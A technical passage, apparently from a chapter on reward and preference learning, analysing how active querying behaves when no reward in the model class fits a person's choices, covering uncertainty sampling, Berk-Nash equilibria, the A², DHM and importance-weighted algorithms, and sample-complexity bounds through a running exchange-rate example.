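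Dasgupta used this example to show that a very common way of querying is inconsistent, meaning that it can miss the best classifier even with unlimited data. His learner gets labels for a few random points, fits a threshold, and then keeps querying the point closest to the threshold. The first few points probably come from the two large groups, which puts the first threshold in what is band 3 here. Every later query also falls in band 3. The learner converges to the threshold with 5 percent error because it is confident about band 2 and never queries it. With prices spaced as they are here, a few random answers are about equally likely to start the estimate on either side of 50.

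The learner's confidence does not help detect a bad estimate. After n questions near the estimate, the standard deviation of w is about 2/(β√n), which is 0.1 after 400 questions with β = 1, whether the estimate is 45 or 52.5. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a learner using information gain should stop when no remaining question is worth its cost. By the approximation above, the next question is expected to provide about 0.72/n bits at either limit, so the learner would stop after the same number of questions and be equally confident in its estimate.

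The Bayesian learner can in principle still recover, because it has not ruled out 45, but the evidence it has gathered near 52.5 counts heavily against it. With β = 1, after 100 questions split evenly between prices just below and just above 52.5, the person would have to refuse a price of 47.5 about 62 times before 45 became the more probable of the two. There is no reason for the learner to ask about 47.5, since it already gives acceptance at that price a probability above 99 percent.

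Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, trace this kind of failure to the learner's using its model twice, to interpret the data and to choose them. They study predictions of a number rather than comparisons. Let f* be the truth, g the best function in the class and f the one learned. The average squared error of f then splits into

E[(g − f*)²] + E[(f − g)²] + 2·E[(g − f*)(f − g)].

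The first term is the unavoidable misfit, and the second is the distance from the best function in the class. The third is positive when the learner's error and the class's error reinforce each other, and negative when they partly cancel. Expected information gain controls neither the third term nor how far the distribution of questions is from the distribution of inputs in use. Tang and colleagues' upper bound on the error is proportional to the largest ratio between how common an input is in use and how common it is in training. For a learner that asks only about prices near 52.5, this ratio grows without limit, so the bound becomes uninformative. Tang and colleagues propose a query rule that also rewards representative questions and questions likely to offset the misfit. Another remedy keeps the learner's questions but gives more weight to answers from regions the learner rarely asks about.

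### Berk-Nash equilibrium

Economists have studied the same feedback in people who act on a wrong model and learn from the results. For example, a shop owner sets prices using a mistaken theory of demand, sees only the sales at those prices, and revises the theory to fit them. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) defines the steady states of this process. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the agent's actions are optimal given its belief, and its belief is the best fit, in Kullback-Leibler divergence, to the data those actions produce.

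Self-confirming equilibrium, an older concept, requires an agent's beliefs to be correct about everything it observes, but they may be wrong about what would happen if it acted differently. Berk-Nash equilibrium also covers agents whose models cannot reproduce what they observe.

A preference learner fits this framework if we treat its questions as actions and the person's answers as results. Its questions are not chosen for profit, but Esponda and Pouzo note in their 2026 chapter that their results do not require profit-seeking. The following is a special case of one of their theorems. Assume that:

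- the learner chooses from finitely many questions and updates by Bayes' rule;
- the rewards' parameters form a closed and bounded set, predictions vary continuously with them, and the prior has full support;
- any answer that some reward considers possible really is possible, and the reverse, with the ratio of probabilities bounded;
- the query rule has no sudden gaps, so that if beliefs approach a limit while the learner keeps asking some question, the rule also permits that question at the limit.

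Then, with probability one, if the share of time spent on each question converges and exactly one reward fits best under the limiting shares, the learner's belief converges to that reward, and every question with a positive limiting share is one the query rule would choose under that belief.

In the example, let the possible prices be 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on, and let the person make a mistake on one answer in a hundred, since the third condition rules out a perfectly predictable person. Under volume removal with β = 1, there are exactly three equilibria. In the first, the learner believes w = 45 and divides its questions equally between 44.95 and 45.05. The other two have the same arrangement around 50 and 52.5. The theorem thus narrows a thousand possible prices to three points where the learner can settle, but it does not rank them or exclude the one at 50, which the learner would leave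 after a small disturbance.

Once a learner is certain of its reward, the expected information gain from any question is zero. Every question is therefore equally good at the limit, and the condition on questions excludes nothing. The relevant question is the one that is best just before certainty, which for exchange rates is again the price nearest the estimate.

In the later paper *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021) study an agent that chooses among finitely many actions for their payoff. An equilibrium action is uniformly strict if it is the only best action under every belief that best fits the data the action produces. They prove that an equilibrium action is uniformly strict if and only if the agent converges to it, with probability as close to one as desired, from any initial belief close enough to a best fit.

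Several actions can pass this test at once. In one of their examples, a seller chooses high or low output and wrongly thinks that a competitor decides without seeing the choice. The competitor actually produces a lot two-thirds of the time after low output and one-third of the time after high output. High output is better for the seller, but a seller who produces little sees a competitor who usually produces a lot, concludes that the market is crowded, and keeps producing little. Either output level can become permanent from any starting belief that does not rule out one of the possibilities. The theorem does not cover learners that choose questions for information, but the exchange-rate example has the same structure, in which early answers determine which of two stable resting points of unequal quality the learner reaches.

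### Beliefs that never settle

The theorem about equilibria applies only if the questions settle down, and they may never do so. This happens when the question the learner would choose under each belief brings evidence against that belief. Suppose the model class contains only two exchange rates, 4 and 6, and the person accepts every price below 5 and refuses every price above it. A learner that leans towards 6 asks about a price above 5, and the refusal moves it towards 4. A learner that leans towards 4 asks about a price below 5, and the acceptance moves it towards 6. The learner can't stay at even odds either, because with β = 1 a single answer about a price near 5 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

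Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017), in *Active learning with a misspecified prior*, show that planning ahead can cause such cycles. In their model, a seller considers two theories of demand, both wrong, and can set a high, middle or low price. The price that is best under each theory produces sales that favour the other theory. At the middle price, both theories predict the same profit, so the seller learns nothing. An impatient seller eventually settles on the middle price, believing the two theories equally likely. A patient seller, with a discount rate below 6/σ², where σ measures the noise in profits, never settles there because it always expects a large benefit from finding out which theory is true. When an agent's model is correct, patience helps it learn the truth. Most preference learners look only one question ahead, so they may avoid this problem, though a short-sighted learner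 can also cycle, as in the example of the two exchange rates above.

Bayesian updating, like strict elimination, can fail badly when the model is only slightly wrong. *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2023) gives general conditions under which beliefs converge, from some starting points or from all. It also shows that when learning is slow, for example because information is costly to acquire, a vanishingly small error in the model can lead to an extreme failure, even though agents with a correct model would have learned the truth.

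### Uncertainty sampling as descent on the error count

Aiming questions at uncertainty can also help a Bayesian learner. In the exchange-rate example, random questions lead the learner to 47.5, with 5 percent disagreement. Questions aimed at uncertainty lead it either to 45, with 2.5 percent disagreement, or to 52.5, with 5 percent. The active learner therefore does at least as well in the limit, and it may find the best reward in the class.

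Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss*, explain why. Let a(w) be the chance that the person accepts a price of w, and d(w) the density of comparisons there. Raising the exchange rate slightly past w turns a predicted refusal into a predicted acceptance, so the disagreement changes at the rate

err′(w) = d(w)·(1 − 2a(w)).

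The estimate moves up by 2/(βn) with probability a(w) and down by the same amount otherwise. Its expected move is therefore

−(2/(βn)) · err′(w)/d(w),

which is a step downhill on the disagreement itself. The learner fits a logistic curve throughout, yet its choice of questions makes it reduce the number of errors. Comparisons far from the estimate, which pull the passive fit towards 47.5, hardly enter.

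Mussmann and Liang prove the general version for classifiers that minimise a convex loss, such as the logistic loss. At each step the learner draws a random batch of unlabelled points and queries the one whose predicted label is least certain. As the batch grows, the expected gradient of the loss on that point approaches a positive multiple of the gradient of the error rate. With enough regularisation (a penalty on large weights), the expected update also points in a direction that reduces the error rate, except where the gradient of the error rate is already tiny.

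Going downhill leads to a local minimum, and 52.5 is one. Mussmann and Liang state this and treat Dasgupta and Hsu's example as an instance of it. Their proof concerns the expected direction of a step and does not show that the learner converges. It assumes a smooth data distribution and requires regularisation that grows roughly as the two-thirds power of the planned number of questions, whereas an ordinary Bayesian prior stays fixed.

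It also matters, particularly for rewards, that the learner picks its uncertain pairs from a random sample of D, so that common pairs come up more often among those it is unsure of. This hardly matters when there is a single exchange rate to learn, because only one trade-off is maximally uncertain. But when there are many features, many pairs are maximally uncertain, and a robot that constructs its own questions, as Sadigh and colleagues' system does, may choose pairs that rarely occur under D. Its steps then may not reduce the disagreement under D.

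In Mussmann and Liang's experiments, the results of uncertainty sampling depended heavily on the starting points. In one experiment, the data form four clusters holding 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of the points, and any straight boundary at a local minimum misclassifies one cluster. Logistic regression trained on randomly sampled data has an error rate of 18 percent. Uncertainty sampling started from two labelled points ended with an error rate near 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent, depending on the two points. They also ran 3,250 trials on 25 real data sets. Some runs ended with fewer errors than training on all the data, but on most data sets the average run did worse for most sizes of the initial random sample. Both the average error and its spread fell as that sample grew.

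As the initial random sample grows, the first estimate of the exchange rate approaches 47.5. This is below 50, so the uncertain questions then lead the estimate down to 45. With 500 random answers, the first estimate is on the right side, below 50, more than 95 percent of the time. This happens when the sample contains more offers from band 2 than from the lower half of band 3, which is also exactly when an exchange rate of 45 makes fewer errors on the sample than one of 52.5. The random answers therefore already determine which of the two limits the learner reaches, and the questions it chooses afterwards only refine the estimate.

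## Discarding a reward only on statistical evidence

An exchange rate of 45 and one of 52.5 give different answers only for prices between those two figures, and the person agrees with 45 on two-thirds of them. A learner could find this out by asking about a random sample of those prices and counting. CAL doesn't count, because it lets the first price it draws from that range decide. A Bayesian learner that has settled near 52.5 hardly ever asks about the lower part of the range. Agnostic active learning does the counting. It gives up on finding a correct reward and instead guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, a reward r̂ with

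err(r̂) ≤ ν + ε,

where the user chooses both δ and ε.

Balcan and colleagues built the first algorithm with this guarantee for arbitrary noise, including misfit. Their proof assumes only that the pairs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The guarantee is hard to achieve because the best reward over the comparison distribution D can do badly on the questions the learner asks. For example, if the learner asks only about prices from 50 to 52.5, the best exchange rate is wrong every time.

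### A-squared: discarding by comparison

The algorithm is called A², for Agnostic Active. It works in rounds, and each round deals with one disagreement region:

1. Draw pairs from D, keep those that fall in the disagreement region, and ask the person about all of them.
2. For every surviving reward, use the answers to compute a lower and an upper bound on how often it disagrees with the person inside the region.
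3. Discard a reward only if its lower bound is above the smallest upper bound of any survivor.
4. If the region is still at least half as probable as it was at the start of the round, roughly triple the sample and go back to step 2. Otherwise, begin a new round with the smaller region and fresh answers.
5. Stop once the probability of the region, multiplied by the gap between the smallest upper bound and the smallest lower bound, is at most ε. Return the reward with the smallest upper bound.

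A single contradicted answer therefore has little effect. Even a reward that contradicts many answers is kept if the other rewards do no better. The conservative cut could discard all of them, because its limit is fixed.

The proof that A² works has three parts. The first concerns the bounds, any of which could be wrong by chance. The algorithm allows the k-th computation to fail with probability at most δ/(k(k + 1)). These limits add up to δ, so all the bounds are correct with probability at least 1 − δ. In that case the best reward in the region always survives. Its lower bound is at most its true rate of disagreement, which is no higher than any other survivor's true rate, and that rate is at most the other survivor's upper bound.

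The second part shows that the best reward inside the region is also the best over D. The disagreement of any reward splits into two:

err(r) = P(region) · (rate inside) + P(outside) · (rate outside).

Outside the region, all the remaining rewards predict the same answers, so the second term, their error there, is the same for all of them. Only the first term can differ, so the best-in-class reward also has the lowest error inside the region, and it is kept in every round.

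The third part follows from the bounds that hold when the algorithm stops. Inside the region, the returned reward's rate of disagreement with the person is at most the smallest upper bound, and the best-in-class reward's rate is at least the smallest lower bound. Multiplying the gap between these two bounds by the probability of the region gives an excess disagreement of at most ε.

The theorem does not rule out that A² runs forever, but with standard statistical bounds it stops with probability at least 1 − δ. It also never needs many more answers than random questioning. Hanneke has since shown, in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, that to leading order the best active algorithm always needs fewer answers than random questioning.

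### A-squared on the exchange rates

To follow A² through the example, suppose the error rates in each sample match the true ones and the bounds lie b percentage points on either side. Step 3 then discards an exchange rate if its error rate inside the current region is more than 2b points above the lowest error rate there. The table shows how small b must become in each round before the region shrinks by half.

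| Round | Disagreement region (prices) | Share of comparisons | Round ends once b is below | Surviving exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 100 | 100% | 11.25 points | 22.5 to 72.5 |
| 2 | 22.5 to 72.5 | 50% | 10 points | 35 to 60 |
| 3 | 35 to 60 | 25% | 7.5 points | 41.25 to 48.75, and 51.25 to 53.75 |
| 4 | 41.25 to 53.75 | 12.5% | 10 points | 42.5 to 47.5 |

Round 3 removes the exchange rates around 50, which are the worst in the middle of the range, and leaves two separate groups. In round 4's region, an exchange rate of 45, from one group, is wrong on 20 percent of the answers, and one of 52.5, from the other, is wrong on 40 percent. Strict elimination would discard both. A² keeps both until the bounds are tighter than 10 points either way. The lower bound for 52.5 is then above 30 percent and the upper bound for 45 is below 30 percent, so A² discards 52.5 and all its neighbours.

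The remaining exchange rates then run from 42.5 to 47.5. All of them imply refusing every price in band 3, so the prices where the best exchange rate, 45, is wrong now lie outside the disagreement region. Inside the region, 45 always matches the person's choices. Each further round halves the region around 45, and the learner converges to the best-in-class reward, with 2.5 percent disagreement.

The bounds are there because real samples don't match the true rates exactly. An unlucky run of early answers from the lower half of band 3 can't make the learner discard 45, because the bounds are still wide when the sample is small. The chance of ending at the wrong exchange rate is at most δ, which the user can set as low as they like. Under CAL, that chance is one in three, however many questions the learner asks.

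The user has to choose ε with some care. The exchange rate of 52.5 has an excess disagreement of 2.5 percentage points. If ε is 3 points, the learner may stop in round 4 before it has separated the two groups, and either exchange rate would then satisfy the guarantee.

### Inferred answers that may be wrong

A² is awkward to run because it needs bounds for every reward in the class, or at least for a fine grid of them, and it starts each round with new answers. Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni avoid both problems in *A general agnostic active learning algorithm* by changing CAL's test for when to ask. Their algorithm, DHM, only needs a procedure that fits a reward to data.

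The learner keeps two lists. T holds the answers the person gave, and S holds the answers the learner inferred. Both start empty. For each pair drawn from D:

1. Among the rewards that agree with every answer in S and prefer A, find the one with the fewest errors on T.
2. Do the same for the rewards that prefer B.
3. Compare the two rewards' error rates on S and T together. If the one that prefers B is worse by more than a margin Δ, record "A is better" in S without asking. Do the reverse if the one that prefers A is worse by more than Δ.
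4. If the difference is smaller than that, ask the person and put the answer in T.

At the end, the learner returns the reward that agrees with all of S and has the fewest errors on T. CAL infers an answer as soon as no surviving reward predicts the opposite. DHM infers one only when the rewards that predict the opposite do clearly worse, so early on it asks many questions that CAL would skip. It has to ask them because the best reward might contradict all of the first handful of answers.

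The learner must agree with the answers in S, which it supplied itself, but it treats the person's real answers in T only as evidence. This is because S is meant to record what the best-in-class reward predicts, and the person sometimes disagrees with that reward. In this sense, Dasgupta and colleagues call the labels in S "completely reliable" and say the ones in T may not be.

Some of the inferred answers will still differ from what the person would have said, but this does no harm because the learner only uses them to compare rewards that agree with all of S. Suppose k of the n answers on record are wrong inferences. Every reward that agrees with S matches those k wrong answers, so it would have made exactly k more errors against the person's real answers. The error rate on the records is therefore too low by k/n for every such reward, and the differences between these rates are exact.

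Suppose that, for 1,000 random prices in the exchange-rate example, the learner has wrongly inferred refusals for all 25 prices in the lower half of band 3, and that its other records are right.

| Exchange rate | Errors against the person's real answers | Errors on the learner's records |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 25 | 0 |
| 47 | 45 | 20 |
| 52.5 | 50 | 75 |

The gap between 45 and 47 is 20 errors in both columns. The records count 25 too many errors for 52.5 because it disagrees with the inferred refusals, but by then the learner no longer considers it, since it contradicts S. The method is therefore sound only if the learner never infers an answer that the best reward would contradict.

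Dasgupta and colleagues prove this by induction. At the start S is empty, so the best reward r* agrees with it. Suppose r* agrees with S so far, and the learner is about to record "A is better" because the best reward that prefers B has an error more than Δ higher than the best reward that prefers A. If r* preferred B, its error would be at least as high, so it would also exceed that of the best reward that prefers A by more than Δ. Replacing every inferred answer with the real one turns the records into an ordinary random sample from D, and doesn't change the error differences between rewards that agree with S. A standard statistical bound therefore applies, and Δ is large enough that, with probability 1 − δ, a gap of this size in the sample means a gap in the same direction over D. The best reward that prefers A would then be better than r* over D, which is impossible because r* is the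 best reward over D. So r* prefers A, as the learner inferred.

After m pairs, counting those the learner didn't ask about, the disagreement of the returned reward is at most

ν + c · (K/m + √(νK/m)), with K = d·log m + log(1/δ),

where c is a constant and d measures how rich the class is. As m grows, everything after ν goes to zero.

Dasgupta explains why DHM doesn't overlook band 2, unlike the learner that always queries the price nearest its current threshold. DHM in effect keeps every exchange rate between the two large bands as a candidate, rather than settling on one after the first few answers, so it continues to query band 2.

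*An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences* (Ailon, 2010) also uses made-up answers, in a method designed for preferences from the start. It considers n items and a person whose preferences may be cyclic, so that no ordering fits them all. The algorithm splits the items into ordered blocks. Placing one block entirely above the next adds almost no disagreements compared with the best possible ordering, while inside the large blocks the preferences are so inconsistent that every ordering has many disagreements. The learner asks about a random sample of pairs inside the blocks and fills in the answers for pairs in different blocks from the block order. A linear reward can then be fitted to the result. Ailon guarantees at most (1 + ε) times the smallest possible number of disagreements, which is stricter than adding a fixed ε when the best ordering has few disagreements.

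### Weighting answers to undo the choice of questions

Another approach lets the learner ask whichever questions are useful and corrects for the selection afterwards. Some correction can also be needed when the answers don't come from humans. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) considers learners that get their comparisons from a language model whose preferences differ from those of the target population. Under the reference distribution, these differences may cancel out and leave the fitted reward at the human target. Choosing the questions changes the distribution, so the differences may no longer cancel and the fitted reward can move away from that target.

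Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2009), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, correct for this with weights. For each pair drawn from D, the learner picks a probability p, based on the pair and everything it has seen so far. It then asks the person about the pair with probability p and gives any answer a weight of 1/p. If p is 1/10, the answer counts ten times because it also represents nine similar pairs that the learner skipped.

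The estimated disagreement of a reward r after n pairs is

êrr(r) = (1/n) · Σ (Qᵢ/pᵢ) · mᵢ(r),

where Qᵢ is 1 if the learner asked about pair i and 0 otherwise, and mᵢ(r) is 1 if r disagrees with the person about that pair. To see that the estimate is unbiased, fix the pair, the answer the person would give, and everything that happened earlier. Only the coin toss is still random. Qᵢ is then pᵢ on average, so the average contribution of the pair is

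(pᵢ/pᵢ) · mᵢ(r) = mᵢ(r),

exactly what it would be if the learner had asked about everything. Averaging over pairs drawn from D gives err(r). The argument makes no assumption about the person or the reward class. It does need the coin toss to be independent of the person's answer, and p must never be zero, since no weight can make up for a question the learner would never ask.

The estimate is right on average, but it could still vary too much to be useful. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that a floor under p prevents this. If p is always at least p_min and the class is finite with N rewards, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimates for all the rewards are within

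(√2/p_min) · √((ln N + ln(2/δ))/n)

of their true values. The proof treats the running total of errors in the estimate as a fair game in which no single step can exceed 1/p_min, and such a game rarely strays far from zero. As n grows the limit shrinks to zero, so the reward with the lowest estimate ends up as good as the best in the class.

This lets the learner move away from 52.5, where it was stuck. Suppose it asks about every price within 1 of its estimate, as before, and about any other price with probability 0.05. Of 10,000 random prices, about 500 fall in band 2. The learner asks about roughly 25 of them and gives each answer a weight of 20. The person refuses all of them, so the estimated disagreement for 52.5 is about 5 percent. A similar calculation gives about 2.5 percent for 45. If the learner picks the exchange rate with the lowest estimated disagreement, it moves to 45.

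A constant floor on p, the probability of asking, wastes queries because the learner keeps asking about prices it has already settled. Beygelzimer and colleagues (2009) propose loss-weighting instead. The learner keeps every reward whose weighted loss is within a shrinking margin of the lowest, and sets p for each pair to the largest difference in loss between any two of those rewards on that pair. Since no two remaining rewards differ by more than p on the pair, its contribution to the difference between their weighted losses is at most 1, even after dividing by p. These differences are therefore reliable without a floor, and the same kind of induction as for DHM shows that the best reward stays in the set. If the loss is a plain count of disagreements, p is 1 inside the disagreement region and 0 outside it. This biases the loss estimates for individual rewards, but not the estimated differences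 between the remaining rewards.

Loss-weighting also works with other losses, such as the logistic loss, but it then converges to the reward that is best by that loss, which may not be the one with the fewest disagreements. With the logistic model of the earlier example, a learner that weights the answers converges to an exchange rate of 47.5, as it would with random questions, and its disagreement there is 5 percent. Weighting corrects for how the questions were chosen, but not for the choice of loss. In this example it also removes the accidental benefit of asking questions the learner is uncertain about, which sometimes leads an unweighted learner to 45.

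Some recent work deliberately chooses a target like 47.5. In *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, Roy, Ren and Yu (2026) use comparisons to learn which language model should answer which prompt. They allow for preferences that no set of scores can reproduce, and define the right scores as those closest to the true preference probabilities in Kullback-Leibler divergence. Their method collects more comparisons of the pairs it is less certain about, then corrects the result for bias from the wrong model. Weighting by 1/p also remains in use, and is one of the main applications in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026).

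### A version that never discards a reward

A², DHM and loss-weighting all rule out rewards permanently. Their proofs show that they rarely rule out the best reward, but only if every bound is valid and the fitting procedure finds the reward with the fewest errors. Finding that reward is already hard for linear rewards and seems infeasible for neural networks. Because a single mistake can permanently exclude the best reward, Beygelzimer and colleagues stopped using a version space in 2010.

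Their replacement uses the weights 1/p and searches the whole class every time. For the k-th pair drawn from D:

1. Find the reward with the lowest weighted error in the whole class.
2. Find the reward with the lowest weighted error among those that predict the opposite answer for this pair.
3. Let G be the gap between the two errors. If G is small enough to be due to chance, ask the person.
4. Otherwise, ask with a probability of roughly (1/G² + 1/G) · C·log k/(k − 1), where C is a constant, and give the answer a weight of one over the exact probability.

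After the last pair, the learner returns the reward with the lowest weighted error, again from the whole class.

In the exchange-rate example, once 45 is in the lead, the best exchange rate at which a price of 51 is acceptable is 52.5, which is 2.5 points behind. The best rate at which a price of 20 is unacceptable is 25 points behind. By the rough formula, the learner is then about 80 times as likely to ask about a price of 51 as about a price of 20. Both probabilities keep falling but never reach zero. If a bad computation had put 52.5 in the lead, the learner would still sometimes ask about band 2, and the large weights on those answers would count against 52.5.

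With no list of survivors, a proof can't show that the best reward r* stays on it. Beygelzimer and colleagues show instead that the leader is never much worse than r*. The danger is a leader whose lead depends on pairs that the learner seldom asked about, since the estimates are least reliable there. Suppose the current leader disagrees with r* on some pair that the learner had less than an even chance of asking about. The probability was low because, at that time, every reward on one side of the question was far behind. By induction r* was close to the front then, so r* was on the favoured side and the present leader was among those far behind. A gap that large could not have closed since then, except by an error in the estimates bigger than the bounds allow. So the leader and r* differ only on pairs that the learner had at least an even chance of asking about. The estimates are good on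 those pairs, and with probability at least 1 − δ, after n − 1 pairs,

err(leader) ≤ ν + √(2C·log n/(n − 1)) + 2C·log n/(n − 1).

They also tried the method with a decision-tree learner, which only approximates the two searches. The tasks were telling handwritten 3s from 5s, recognising all ten digits, and a standard data-mining benchmark. In each case, after the same number of examples seen, the active learner's test error was about the same as that of a learner that had every label. Learners without weights often fail to achieve this. The method did so even with approximate searches, though three tasks are not many.

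An engineer can also reuse the weighted answers with a different reward class, because the estimate is unbiased for any reward. Suppose again that the engineer adds the missing feature for the distrusted supplier whose offers make up band 2. One reward now fits perfectly, and it makes no errors on the weighted records because, unlike CAL's, they contain only real answers. Estimates for other rewards may be noisy, because some answers carry large weights, but they are not skewed towards the old class.

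### What goes to zero and what stays

As the number of pairs grows, the excess disagreement ε goes to zero for all these algorithms, with probability at least 1 − δ, but the misfit rate ν does not change. In the example, the learner ends at an exchange rate of 45 and keeps predicting that the person will refuse prices from 50 to 52.5, although the person always accepts them.

A small misfit adds little to the final disagreement. If a person's answers change on a share η of comparisons, each reward's disagreement changes by at most η, and so does the minimum, ν. Strict elimination lacks this property. In the earlier example, a misfit of 0.1 percent led binary search to wrongly refuse about 40 percent of all offers, while an agnostic learner's disagreement converges to 0.1 percent.

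The guarantee limits how often the reward is wrong but not how far its weights can move, so the reward can still jump. In the example with four price bands, suppose that band 2 held 2.4 percent of the comparisons instead of 5, with the difference going to band 1. An exchange rate of 52.5 would then disagree with the person on 2.4 percent of comparisons, while a rate of 45 would disagree on 2.5 percent, so 52.5 would be the best in the class. Near that point, a tiny change in how common each offer is can switch the learner's final answer between the two rates while barely changing how often it disagrees with the person.

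The algorithms also differ in what they reveal about ν. A² can find a nearly best reward with fewer answers than it would need to measure that reward's error rate, because it never has to measure the mistakes that all the surviving rewards share. After round 4 in the example, A² no longer asks about the 2.5 percent of comparisons that an exchange rate of 45 gets wrong, so 45 agrees with every new answer. An importance-weighted learner with a floor under p still occasionally asks about those comparisons, and its estimate of the error rate for 45 converges to 2.5 percent.

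## What the best-in-class guarantee costs and assumes

With enough questions, an agnostic learner in the exchange-rate example ends at 45, the best exchange rate in the class. The number of questions needed depends heavily on the misfit rate ν. The guarantee also requires the learner to draw its questions from the comparison distribution D and to minimise the number of disagreements. Many reward learners instead generate their own questions and minimise a smooth loss, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

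### The disagreement coefficient

Asking only inside the disagreement region saves answers if the region shrinks as the learner closes in on the best-in-class reward, r*. Suppose the surviving rewards are those that differ from r* on at most a share s of comparisons. The disagreement region can still be much larger than s, because one survivor may differ from r* on some pairs and another survivor on others. The disagreement coefficient is the largest this ratio can get:

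θ = the largest value, over all s > 0, of P(disagreement region of the rewards within s of r*) / s.

For exchange rates, θ is 2. Suppose each unit on the price scale holds one percent of the comparisons, and take s = 5 percent. The exchange rates that differ from 45 on at most 5 percent of comparisons are those from 40 to 50. These rates disagree with one another about prices between 40 and 50, which make up 10 percent of comparisons, so the ratio is 10/5 = 2. The ratio is the same for any smaller s, and it falls for a large s because the end of the scale cuts off the range.

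A slightly richer class can have a much larger coefficient. Suppose the person also distrusts very low prices, so that each reward accepts a range of prices with a lower and an upper limit. If the best range holds only 1 percent of the comparisons, a tiny range anywhere else on the scale differs from it on barely more than 1 percent. Rewards that close to the best one therefore disagree between them about every price, and θ is at least 100. Dasgupta points out that this large value comes from the initial search. Once the learner has found roughly where the range lies, the ratio drops to 4.

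For a linear reward with d features, θ is at most about √d if the feature differences point in every direction equally often. Other classes need their own calculation, and *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) derives an upper bound on θ for decision trees.

### How the number of answers grows

With misfit, CAL's θ·d·log(1/ε) answers become, in the bound for DHM,

θ · (d·log²(1/ε) + d·ν²/ε²),

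leaving out smaller logarithmic factors. A learner that asks random questions needs at least on the order of d/ε + d·ν/ε².

The extra factor of ν comes from the questions the active learner can skip. When errors occur at a rate of about ν, the error rate measured over n pairs fluctuates by about √(ν/n), so it takes about ν/ε² pairs to detect a gap of ε between two rewards' error rates. A learner that picks questions at random has to ask about all of these pairs. But wherever two rewards differ, one of them is wrong, so a reward that disagrees with the human judgements on at most ν + ε of comparisons differs from r* on at most 2ν + ε of them. Once only such rewards survive, the disagreement region holds at most θ(2ν + ε) of comparisons, and the active learner can skip everything outside it. For small ε, it therefore needs answers for only about a fraction 2θν of the pairs.

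No algorithm can avoid the ν²/ε² term in general. Kääriäinen proved in 2006 that active learning under arbitrary noise requires on the order of 1/ε² questions. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford refined this in 2009 by showing that, for any class of finite richness d, some comparisons and answers force every active learner to ask on the order of d·ν²/ε² questions.

Here are the two main terms for ε = 0.01, with d and all constants dropped:

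| Misfit rate ν | Random questions, ν/ε² | Active learner, ν²/ε² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 250 | 6.25 | 40 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 400 | 5 |

The ratio is 1/ν, so the saving shrinks as the class fits the person's values less well. The 40-fold figure also overstates the saving, because it leaves out terms that matter when ν is small. With natural logarithms and θ = 2, the full expressions give about 55 answers instead of 350 in the first row, and about 840 instead of 2,100 in the second. These expressions describe only orders of growth, so they don't predict how many questions a real system would ask.

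In the example with four price bands, the exchange rates of 45 and 52.5 differ on 7.5 percent of comparisons, and the person sides with 45 on two-thirds of those. To be 99 percent sure which rate is better, a learner has to ask roughly 45 questions at random prices in the range where the two rates differ. If it draws prices from the whole scale instead, it needs about 600 questions to get 45 in that range.

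Dasgupta's survey includes a simulation with linear classifiers in ten dimensions, where the best one has an error of 5 percent. DHM processed 500 points and requested fewer than 70 labels. After about 50 labels, it was as accurate as random querying would be after about 500. It had no advantage until its error fell to about 8 percent, so all of the gain came in the last three percentage points. Dasgupta also set the margin for discarding classifiers using the best classifier's actual errors, which are unknown in practice. Standard statistical bounds give much wider margins, and the learner then requests far too many labels.

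The DHM bound also contains the factor θ, so it is lower than the d·ν/ε² of random questioning only if θν is below 1. For a linear reward with 100 features, θ can be around 10, so the bound shows no saving once ν reaches 10 percent. Hanneke removed this limitation at NeurIPS 2025 with a new algorithm that achieves the optimal number of answers. The leading term of that number, which dominates when ε is small, is always smaller than for random questioning, by a factor proportional to ν. Earlier general analyses had the disagreement coefficient θ or a similar quantity in that term, so they showed a gain only for some classes. Hanneke's result means that every reward class gains from active questions when no reward fits, although the gain shrinks as the fit gets worse.

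### Orderly misfit can cost as much as randomness

When no reward in the class fits a person's judgements, learning can require on the order of 1/ε² answers, even if the person always gives the same answer to the same question. Kääriäinen showed this, and Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021) explain in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* that it can happen with a class of just two functions.

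We can build such a case from prices. Let the class contain only two exchange rates, 0 and 100, so that every offer is unacceptable under one reward and acceptable under the other. The person has a fixed answer for each price, but the acceptable prices are scattered over the whole scale without any pattern. They make up either 51 or 49 percent of comparisons, and the learner has to find out which. The two rewards give opposite answers at every price, so there are no uninformative comparisons to skip, and each answer is about as informative as one toss of a slightly biased coin. To be 99 percent sure, the learner needs about 13,500 answers, whether or not it chooses its questions.

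When errors are truly random, the learner can need far fewer questions. Under bounded noise, also called Massart noise, each answer differs from what the true reward predicts with a probability that stays below some limit under one half. If the true reward is in the class, active learning then works about as well as with perfect answers. For example, if a person errs a quarter of the time, independently on each answer, the learner can ask each question about 20 times and take the majority, which is wrong only about 1 percent of the time. Binary search still works, with about 20 times as many questions.

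Bounded noise usually doesn't help if the class is wrong. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy prove that when the true reward may lie outside the class, bounded noise allows exponential savings under every distribution if and only if the star number and the diameter are both finite. The star number is the largest value the disagreement coefficient can take under any distribution, and the diameter is the largest number of comparisons on which two members of the class differ. Exchange rates have a star number of 2, but the rates 45 and 52.5 differ on infinitely many prices, so the diameter is infinite. With a fixed catalogue of outcomes the diameter is finite, and the learner can in principle settle every disputed pair by asking about it repeatedly, though a catalogue of 1,000 outcomes already has about half a million pairs.

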